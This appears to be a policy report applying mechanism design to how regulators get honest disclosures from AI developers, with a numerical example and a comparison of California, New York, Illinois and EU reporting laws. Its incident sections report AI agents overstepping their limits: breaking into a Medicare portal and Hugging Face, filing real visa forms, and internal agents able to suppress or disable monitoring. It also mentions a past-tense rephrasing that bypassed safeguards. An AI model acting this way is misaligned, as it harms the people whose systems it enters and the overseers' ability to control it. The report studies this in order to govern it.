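# Eliciting capability and risk information from AI developers through repeated disclosure

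## The regulator's information problem

A company that builds an advanced AI model runs the tests, keeps the logs and usually sees the failures first, so it learns things about the model that outsiders cannot easily learn. A public authority that must decide whether to permit the model, restrict it or inspect its maker therefore depends heavily on what the company reports. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, and they have a large body of theory on how the less informed side can get the better informed side to reveal the truth. The problem is harder with AI because the same few developers report repeatedly, and each can expect its admissions to affect how the authority treats it later.

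Here, "regulator" means any public body with power over how a developer builds or releases its models, and the evaluators who advise that body.

### What the developer knows

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that developers know and policymakers often do not: the data used to build a model, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations. These evaluations include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a computer network on its own. A test score means little to someone who does not know how the testers got it. Models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere, and a developer that ran a test twenty times with different prompts and tools has a far better idea of what the model can do at its best than someone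 who sees only the one published score.

Developers also see when their safeguards fail. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from carrying out a harmful request, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have bypassed some safeguards simply by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. A developer can search its own records to see which tricks work and how often, while outsiders know only about the tricks that somebody publishes.

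Regulators know least about models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that regulators can learn about a released model without its developer's cooperation, because users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. These sources don't exist for a model that only employees use. Regulators cannot find out on their own which internal models exist, what they can do or what the company uses them for, even though such models may lack refusal training and have write access to the company's code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sorts the missing information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

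Near misses, in which something goes wrong but little harm follows, can leave hardly any trace outside the developer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

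A regulator may learn of an incident only because the developer reports it, as an Australian case shows. In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while looking for figures on medicine spending. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agent got in on 18 June, that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, and that another 30 days passed before the company gave notice. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the notice went to a general public inbox. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later agreed before a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without that email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

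A regulator can get from a developer only what the developer has made the effort to find out, and the developer does not know everything either. For the first 54 days of the Medicare incident, OpenAI knew no more about it than the Australian government did. Stimson (2026) reports that OpenAI also took a week to realize that its agent was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since been using its models to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, which Information Age reports costs more than $500,000 a day.

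### Why it may keep quiet

A frank report can hurt the company that files it. The regulator may respond to a bad test result by restricting the model or delaying its release, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. A frank report could also expose the company to liability by giving claimants evidence they would otherwise lack. Bengio and colleagues observe that people harmed by an AI system struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information on how they manage risk. Disclosure can also damage a developer's reputation, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests removing developers' names from damaging reports before rival companies and outside experts see them.

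OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union's AI Office, although Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether the law required it to. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The break-in was in the news anyway, so the Office might well have investigated without the report. But a developer with a less public incident could conclude that reporting it would invite an investigation.

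Developers can have legitimate reasons to withhold information. They have trade secrets to protect, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that details about a system and its risks can help criminals and state actors break its safeguards. OpenAI said of the Australian delay that it had wanted more of the facts first, and it has apologised for waiting. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. A regulator cannot easily tell whether a developer is being cautious or protecting its own interests. None of these episodes shows a developer hiding a dangerous capability from a regulator that had asked about it. The main reason to expect that some would is that they have incentives to do so.

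### Why the regulator needs it

Without the developer's information, a regulator may fail to restrict a dangerous model or may burden a safe one. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, accordingly give regulation two competing goals: keeping providers who break the rules out of the market and keeping those who follow them in. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. But if officials restrict every model as a precaution, useful products arrive late or not at all.

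*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lists "visibility" for regulators as one of three building blocks for governing the most capable models, along with safety standards and the means to enforce them. It proposes four ways to provide visibility: a framework for voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits by the regulator or a third party, and legal protection for whistleblowers. It warns that a regulator that did not understand the technology would aim at the wrong targets or do harm by accident. It also recommends that regulators collect only clearly necessary information and let few staff see it, to prevent leaks to adversaries. Its discussion of visibility does not work out why a developer would report truthfully through these channels when the truth might bring a restriction,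 which is the harder part of the problem.

Two years later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) still found "systemic opacity" in the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. California, New York and the European Union have passed reporting laws. Even so, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent break-ins from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies the agents had breached and the developers' own announcements.

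### The terms

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with such problems. It studies which rules would lead self-interested people who know more than the rule-maker to bring about the result the rule-maker wants. Singh and colleagues treat AI regulation as a mechanism design problem.

*Private information* is what the developer knows about its models' capabilities, risks and incidents but the regulator does not. *Treatment* is the permission, restriction, inspection or penalty the developer receives from the regulator after a report.

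A developer's report can contain *claims*, which the regulator cannot verify from the report itself, and *hard evidence*, which the developer can withhold but cannot easily fake. For example, the statement "our model gives no useful help with pathogens" is a claim, and the complete logs of the tests behind it are hard evidence. The logs must be complete because a developer could remove the worst runs without faking any of the rest. The regulator also needs expertise to ask for the right material. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which looks at legal disputes, lists expertise among seven sources of the developer's advantage, along with access to the model, its documentation and the logs of its use.

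A rule is *incentive compatible* if telling the truth is the developer's best choice under it. Such a rule does not rely on goodwill, but it usually requires concessions from the regulator. A developer with something to hide loses an advantage by disclosing it, and the regulator may have to compensate with a lighter restriction, a quicker review or a smaller fine than the facts alone would justify. The advantage that the regulator must leave the developer in return for the truth is called the *information rent*.

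The developer will count on that advantage only if it believes the regulator's promise. *Commitment* is the regulator's ability to bind itself now to how it will use a disclosure later. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) treats this ability as central to the field, and most of the field's standard results assume it. Real authorities have it only in part. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a theoretical paper on long-term contracts, describes the temptation to break such promises. Once the other side has revealed what it knows, the party that offered good terms gains by going back on them.

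If the rules fail, the likely outcome is *pooling*, in which safe and dangerous developers submit similar reports and the regulator learns nothing from them. The regulator then treats some developers in ways that do not fit their true risk. The resulting harm and wasted cost are called the *allocation loss*.

### One round, and the next

A *round* is one cycle of report, check and decision. It runs roughly as follows.

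1. A date in the calendar, the release of a model or an incident starts the round.
2. The regulator states what it wants to know and, so far as it can commit, how it will respond to each possible answer.
3. The developer looks at its own tests and logs and decides what to claim, what evidence to attach and what to leave out.
4. The regulator revises its opinion of the developer and chooses a treatment.
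5. The consequences follow. Harm occurs or it does not, and an audit may uncover a concealment, for which the developer pays a fine.

A regulator can also check a report before it decides on treatment. The numerical example below puts the audit at the end, which is worse for the regulator because it has already acted on the report by then.

After the fifth step, the regulator faces the same developer again, and some facts about it still hold. A model that can break into protected networks in March can still do so in June, and its successor probably can too. Poor security and careless testing also tend to last. Other facts change quickly. Kwon and Casper note that companies can retrain internal models and connect them to new tools continuously, with no release date to mark the change. The regulator therefore needs fresh reports, but each report also helps it predict the developer's capabilities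 and risks in later rounds. An honest answer may therefore bring the developer harsher terms later, and the concealment this prospect causes is known as the ratchet effect.

One developer's disclosure can also lead to requirements for others. According to Hoefer, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that all AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and within days it put an official in charge of designing a reporting process.

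### A running example

Using one set of numbers for all the remedies makes it possible to compare them. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Nobody can confidently supply such numbers for real models because, as *The Closing Window* concedes, it is hard to infer a level of risk from a benchmark result.

A developer has a dangerous capability with probability 0.2. If it has the capability in one round, it still has it in the next. The developer knows whether it has the capability, but the regulator knows only the probability and can choose either strict or light treatment. Strict treatment prevents the harm but imposes a loss of 10 a round on the developer, through delay and lost business. The regulator counts this loss because the public goes without something useful. Light treatment causes no loss if the developer is safe, but if the developer is dangerous, it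 leads to expected harm of 30 a round to other people.

A regulator with full information treats the dangerous developer strictly and the safe one lightly, so its expected loss per round is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. A regulator that knows only the probability that a developer is dangerous has to treat every developer alike. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 if it treats them all lightly. If it treats them all strictly, it loses 10 whether or not the developer is dangerous.

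| Policy | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe | Expected loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Light for all | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Strict for all | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best uninformed policy is light treatment for all, with a loss of 6, so full information reduces the loss by 6 − 2 = 4 a round. The allocation loss under pooling is also 4, because when every developer reports that it is safe, the regulator's estimate of the probability of danger stays at 0.2. Strict treatment is better only if that probability is above one third, since only then does the expected harm exceed 10, the loss from strict treatment. The regulator therefore treats every developer lightly, which is what the dangerous developer wants.

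The value of information depends on the size of the harm. When light treatment of a dangerous developer causes harm of 30, as originally assumed, the whole gain from full information comes from catching the dangerous developer. If the harm were 300, light treatment for all would produce a loss of 60, so an uninformed regulator would be strict with everyone, at a loss of 10. Full information would still reduce the loss to 2. It would therefore be worth 8 a round, and the whole gain would come from sparing safe developers an unnecessary restriction.

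If the developer conceals something, an audit at the end of the round finds it with probability 0.1. The law caps fines at 50, and a fine only moves money from the developer to the state, so it does not enter the regulator's loss. Both sides give each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so a saving of 4 in every round is worth 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 today. The audit and the fine do not affect the three benchmark losses. They matter once the developer chooses what to report, which later sections examine by changing one thing in this example at a time.

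## Choosing what developers must report, and when

Legislators usually decide what a developer must report before the developer decides how frankly to report it. A reporting law specifies which facts the developer must disclose, what event or date makes a report due, who may read the report, and what they may do with it. The statutes cover how reports may be used in the least detail, although this matters most to a developer deciding how much to admit.

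*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Noam Kolt and colleagues, set out an early plan for such reporting in 2024, when no American state required it by law. Developers would report safety-critical information to government, other developers and independent experts, and each group would receive the information it could use. In June 2025, an expert report to California's governor recommended an incident-reporting system like those in healthcare and transport. According to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report For AI Governance*, developers would have to report incidents, while users could do so voluntarily.

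California then passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

The three state laws cover much the same companies. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law has the same scope, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and DLA Piper (2026) finds all three laws very similar apart from the audits that Illinois requires. The EU act covers more models because it presumes that a model poses systemic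 risk once its training passes 10^25 operations.

### Which facts

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

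Most of what the regulator gets this way is the developer's own claims. The developer writes its safety framework, sets the thresholds in it and summarizes its own assessments. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 observed that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Two honest developers can therefore publish reports that nobody can compare, and a developer that runs few tests has few results to summarize. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

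The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Providers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A provider that signs the code sends the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to explain why the provider considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It also has to include random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests, which are stronger evidence than a summary but far less complete than full logs.

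Incident reports contain very little. SB 53 asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The harder question is which events qualify. The statute lists four:

- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
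- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably meets none of these conditions. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth condition might cover an agent that hid its actions from OpenAI, but only if the episode also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold for this reason. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of September 2026 told state agencies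 to work out how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

The agencies responded on 16 November with a report called "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". It recommends more incident reporting and, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), baseline standards set by the state rather than by the companies. Common standards would make reports easier to compare and give a developer less room to define its own framework in a way that excludes a troublesome result. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

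### Release, calendar or incident

A developer reporting at release has fresh test results and strong reasons to present them favorably. SB 53 lets the developer publish the report with the model, so the state may have no time to consider the results before the public can use the model. The report also covers only the released version.

One advantage of calendar reports is that the regulator knows when one is missing and can ask the developer for it. When no incident report arrives, the regulator can't tell whether there was no incident, the developer failed to notice one, or the developer decided not to report it. Calendar reports also suit models that change continuously without a release. Their weakness is delay, since with quarterly reports the regulator may not learn of an event until three months after it happens.

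SB 53 requires large developers to report to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, with a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. A developer may substitute another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. New York's law is stricter. According to Davis Polk, a developer there needs the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. Both states require only a summary, which lets the developer choose what to pass on. The EU code also sets a schedule for released models, with signatories updating the reports on their most capable ones at least every six months, with some exceptions. Regular updates can strengthen the ratchet effect, because they give the regulator a history of each developer.

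In incident reporting, the deadline gets most of the public attention. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Illinois also allows 72 hours, which Carahsoft says start when the developer learns of the incident. The EU code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. California's November recommendations would cut the state's 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

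When each state deadline starts depends on what the developer knows. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in on 11 August. If the incident had qualified, California's current deadline would have required a report by 26 August and the proposed one by 13 August, both well before the company gave notice in September. No deadline would have produced a report during the 54 days before discovery.

In the running example, suppose that a round lasts 90 days, that harm builds up evenly over it and that the regulator turns strict as soon as it receives a truthful report. Treating a dangerous developer lightly rather than strictly causes 30 − 10 = 20 more units of harm per round, or about 0.22 a day. Fifty-four days without discovery therefore add 54 × 20 ÷ 90 = 12 units. A further 15 days before the report add 3.3, while two days add 0.4. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to two would prevent 2.9 units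 of harm, and finding the problem at once would prevent 12.

These figures are based on steady harm, and for a fast-moving attack a few days could matter far more. They still point to a gap in the incident rules. The reporting deadline starts only when a developer finds an incident, so a developer that searches its records takes on more duties than one that doesn't. A report due on a regular schedule could narrow the gap by requiring each developer to state what it searched, over what period and with what result, even when it found nothing. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer identifies incidents, but it doesn't require regular reports on the search.

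### Public or confidential

Under SB 53, release reports are public, and the other two kinds go to the state in confidence. Publication lets rivals, researchers and customers compare a developer's account with what they see of the model. It also lets criminals read the reports, so the statute permits redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The statute gives no official a specific right to inspect it.

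Developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries through a portal hosted by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the public can also use to report incidents. The reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES must also restrict access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. According to IRMI, New York has a similar public records exemption for incident reports.

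Confidentiality removes one reason for developers to withhold information, fear of bad publicity, and lets them describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from pointing out what a report omits or noticing that officials have done nothing with it. Both states plan to publish annual accounts to make up for this. California's will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, but there are so few large developers that anonymity may not hide who they are. Most readers would be able to identify the developer from an anonymized account of several hundred agents attacking a platform for sharing AI models.

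### What the recipient may do with a report

SB 53 allows Cal OES or the Attorney General to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and security more broadly, but the developer has no veto. The clause does not mention summaries of risk from internal use. The need-to-know rule suggests that those summaries should stay inside Cal OES, though the statute does not expressly ban sharing them. New York's regulator will be able to send both incident reports and risk summaries to other authorities, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

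SB 53 leaves largely open what happens to a developer after it reports an incident, so the state has made no commitment in the sense used in the first section. The act requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but it doesn't specify any action after the review or give the office power to restrict a model based on a report. No clause stops the Attorney General from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and none promises milder treatment in return for candour. The act also says that its duties do not limit rights or remedies under other laws. A developer's lawyer can therefore tell the company who might see a report, but not how the company will be treated as a result.

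The EU act spells out the possible consequences more fully, though a provider doesn't know in advance which ones it will face. The Commission may request documents or further information to assess compliance, and it must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. The AI Office may evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code, if the answers are insufficient or if the office is investigating systemic risk. The Commission may then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets throughout, but don't prevent the Commission from acting on what it learns.

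| Law and trigger | Content | Recipient | Confidentiality | Permitted later use | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: release | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk summaries | Public | Redactions, with reasons | No limit stated | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California: every three months, or developer's schedule | Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Cal OES | Exempt from records law; need-to-know access | No rule on transfer or on use against the developer | As above |
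| California: incident, 15 days or 24 hours | Date, reasons, short statement, whether internal use | Cal OES; another suitable authority in 24-hour cases | Exempt from records law | Transfer to other state bodies and federal government; anonymized annual report; no rule on use against the developer | As above |
| New York, from 2027: incident within 72 hours; quarterly risk filing | Much as in California | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports exempt from records law | Transfer to other authorities; annual public report | $1 million, then $3 million |
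| Illinois, from 2027: incident within 72 hours; yearly audit from 2028 | Incident; compliance with the act and internal controls | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Public summary and redacted audit report | Enforcement by the Attorney General, who receives the reports directly | Civil penalties |
| EU code: market release and updates; incident within 2 to 15 days | Model report with reasons and test samples; incident facts | AI Office | Trade-secret protection | Compliance checks, evaluation, restriction or withdrawal | Under the act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
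| EU act: Commission request | Technical documents and further information | Commission | Trade-secret protection | As above, for the purpose stated in the request | As above |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU penalty would be $600 million, which is 600 times the $1 million California can collect for one violation. OpenAI reportedly spends more than $1 million every two days searching its data for further incidents. Smaller frontier developers in California must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

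Illinois gets a different kind of information from its yearly audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as an independent check on whether a large developer has met the act's obligations and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The audit can therefore show that a company ignored its own framework, but a company that complies fully may pass even if its model is dangerous. Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws also required audits. California's would have started in 2030, but the final act has none, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped its own in an earlier amendment.

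A state can later use a developer's disclosures to sue it. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, a figure OpenAI gave Bonta's office. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also relies on OpenAI's public statement that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. He seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation, an amount that does not come from SB 53's penalty scale.

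The state may well be right to sue. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency and of misleading the public about safety, and no court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta's office had served a subpoena in October, so some of what OpenAI told him may not have been voluntary. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it will keep sharing information with his office. Developers can now see that their own figures can end up in a complaint, and that nothing in SB 53 would have prevented this even if OpenAI had submitted the figures through the Cal OES portal. But one lawsuit can't establish that developers will now report less.

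The November recommendations would let officials order an immediate shutdown of a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, reports that the order would take effect before any court reviewed it, that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat, and that the developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Fast reports are of little use unless the regulator has some power of this kind. But the package would have developers admit more, and sooner, while giving the state a much harsher way to respond. Developers could at least use the limits on shutdown orders to judge which admissions are unlikely to trigger one.

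### Models that stay inside the company

In principle, SB 53 covers internal models. It defines a frontier developer by the models it trains, so a company can be covered before it has released anything. The developer's framework must address risks from internal use, and an incident involving an internal model counts if it meets one of the four conditions. But "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a release report for a model it uses only internally. The quarterly summary partly fills this gap, but it covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer whose framework calls for no assessment of a particular model may have nothing to summarize.

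Coverage of internal models is less certain in the EU, because the EU act's duties mostly attach to models that a provider places on the market. A recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, indicates that the act may not cover a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Kwon and Casper list ambiguity about scope as one way internal systems can escape regulation. This ambiguity also helps explain why lawyers could doubt that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, since the agents responsible were running in an internal test.

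A regulator may have to establish that the law covers an internal model before it can demand documents about it. Coverage can depend on how much computing power went into training, what the company uses the model for and whether a product relies on it. The company holds those facts, and the regulator needs its reporting powers to get them. A European Commission request for information goes to the provider of a particular model, so it is of little use if the Commission doesn't know the model exists. California's legislature recognized part of this problem in SB 53, which instructs the Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the act's definitions, whether outsiders can verify that a company or model is covered.

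Regulators can attach a reporting duty to the company instead of the model, as New York partly does. Large frontier developers must register and renew a disclosure statement at least every two years, and the state can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. New York's definition of these developers depends partly on revenue, which is much easier for outsiders to check than the existence of an unreleased model, but it also requires that the company has trained a frontier model.

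A regulator could require every company on the register to list its internal models above the computing threshold each quarter, or to state that it has none. A company hiding a model would then have to make a false statement, whereas today it may only have to stay silent. That would make concealment riskier, but the regulator would still need a way to discover the false statement.

California's November report recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build new ones. The state could collect the figure with the internal-use summaries it already receives every three months. Officials who saw a sharp rise would know that something had changed inside a company, even if they had never heard of the model involved, and could ask about it. The measure is crude, because the same computing power can support harmless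 experiments or rapid progress towards a dangerous system, and developers have some freedom in deciding which work counts as automation. The report also recommends allowing the state to cap the use of AI to design AI. Developers would then have a reason to count less work as automation, since officials might use the figure to restrict them.

### Filings so far

There is very little public evidence of how well developers comply with the state laws. SB 53 is the only one of the three in force, and most of what developers file under it is confidential. Cal OES's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the official page for it, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August 2026. The report will cover only incidents that developers or the public chose to report and that Cal OES has reviewed. A low count could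 mean that models are safe, that the reporting threshold is high, or that incidents went unreported.

New York is still setting up its system for reporting under the RAISE Act. Its Department of Financial Services has opened a registration portal, and The Paypers reports that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January. A new evaluation centre at Binghamton University will help the state review their safety frameworks. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements. The Department can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could correct a badly chosen question without waiting for a new statute.

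In Europe, the best-known test so far is OpenAI's report on Hugging Face. The AI Office's investigation and Bonta's lawsuit are two prominent cases in which officials acted after a developer described its own failures. Both concern a break-in that was already public, so they provide little evidence about how developers handle failures nobody else has noticed.

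## Making one report truthful

Suppose that a regulator and a developer deal with each other only once. The developer weighs what it would gain from a false report against what it might lose. The regulator can shift that balance by increasing what the developer stands to lose by lying or by reducing what it loses by telling the truth.

### The price of a false report

In the running example, only the dangerous developer has a reason to lie. If it admits to the dangerous capability, it gets strict treatment and loses 10. If it claims to be safe, it gets light treatment and loses nothing unless the audit finds the lie. The truth is its best choice when:

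audit probability × fine ≥ cost of strict treatment

The audit detects concealment with probability 0.1, so the fine would have to reach 100 for the expected fine to match the 10 that a lie saves. But the law caps fines at 50, so a lie costs the dangerous developer only 5 on average, and it lies. Its report looks the same as a safe developer's honest one, so the result is pooling again, and the regulator's expected loss is 6.

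If the cap is fixed, the regulator can double the audit probability to 0.2. The expected fine is then 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is just enough to deter lying, assuming a developer with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth. The regulator's loss falls from 6 to 2, so better auditing is worthwhile if it costs less than 4.

Actual penalties can fall far short of this condition. Even if an audit were certain to expose a false statement, SB 53's $1 million penalty alone would deter only a developer that would lose less than $1 million by telling the truth. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion $600 million. With the example's audit probability of 0.1, that fine would outweigh a gain of up to $60 million, but a company could lose more than $60 million if a regulator delayed an important model.

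The calculation assumes that an audit never finds an honest developer guilty of false reporting and that the developer knows whether its model is dangerous. A developer that has not run the tests cannot lie about the results, so heavy fines for false reports could discourage testing unless the law requires it.

### Why the truth costs the regulator something

When the regulator can raise neither the fine nor the audit probability, it has to reduce the developer's loss from reporting honestly. The dangerous developer can limit its expected loss to 5 by lying, so it will admit the danger only if it loses no more than 5 by doing so. Strict treatment would impose a loss of 10, so the regulator must reduce that loss by 5. This reduction is the information rent in this example.

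The regulator could pay the rent in money, by treating the developer strictly and giving it 5. A safe developer would not claim to be dangerous, because it would lose 10 to gain 5. But few legislatures would vote to pay companies for admitting they had built something dangerous, and the payments might encourage companies to build it.

The regulator could instead soften the treatment. Suppose half-strict treatment imposes a loss of 5 on the developer and prevents half of the expected harm of 30. The loss from a dangerous developer is then 5 + 15 = 20, and the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4.

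| Rule for a developer that admits danger | Dangerous developer's best choice | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strict treatment, audit probability 0.1 | Lie | 6 |
| Strict treatment, audit probability 0.2 | Truth | 2, plus the cost of more auditing |
| Strict treatment and a payment of 5 | Truth | 2, plus any cost of raising the money |
| Half-strict treatment | Truth | 4 |

A regulator cannot avoid the rent by using a more elaborate procedure, such as a longer questionnaire or several stages of negotiation. This follows from the *revelation principle*, which Singh and colleagues trace to work by Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson in the 1970s. In any procedure, a dangerous developer has a best strategy, and so does a safe one. The regulator could replace the procedure with a single question, "Are you dangerous?", and promise to carry out the matching strategy on the developer's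 behalf. Neither developer would gain by lying, because a lie would only get it the other's strategy, which it could have chosen in the original procedure but did not want.

A simple procedure in which developers tell the truth can therefore achieve whatever a complicated one can. The regulator can find the best possible result by comparing only rules under which honesty is a developer's best choice. With an audit probability of 0.1 and a fine of 50, each such rule must either leave the dangerous developer its rent or treat developers that claim to be safe more harshly. The principle also depends on the regulator being committed to its promise.

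David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out the trade-off between rents and good decisions in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982). Suppose a regulator buys from a monopoly whose cost is either £8 or £10 a unit, and only the company knows which. If the regulator offers £10 a unit for 10 units to a company that reports high costs, a low-cost company can also report high costs and make £20 in profit. It will report its low costs only if that earns it at least £20. The regulator can reduce this rent by buying less from a company that reports high costs. If it buys only 6 units, lying earns the company only £12. The regulator then goes without four useful units whenever costs are high, and it accepts this distortion to save money whenever they are low.

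In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added the complication that the regulator can see what a company spends but not how hard it tries to save. Their regulator offers a menu of contracts. Oxera, an economics consultancy, explains that a company with low costs prefers a contract that lets it keep most of its savings, while a company with high costs prefers one that shares more of the costs with its customers. A company's choice therefore reveals whether its costs are high or low. The drawback is that the high-cost company has less reason to economize.

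The dangerous AI developer is like the low-cost company, because each gains by lying about its type. The equivalent distortion would be to burden every developer that claims to be safe. A burden of 1 would make lying less attractive and cut the payment needed for an honest admission from 5 to 4. But safe developers are four times as common as dangerous ones, so on average the burden would cost 0.8 and save 0.2 in payments. It would make sense only if dangerous developers were much more common or public money were very expensive to raise.

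### Ofgem's menu for honest forecasts

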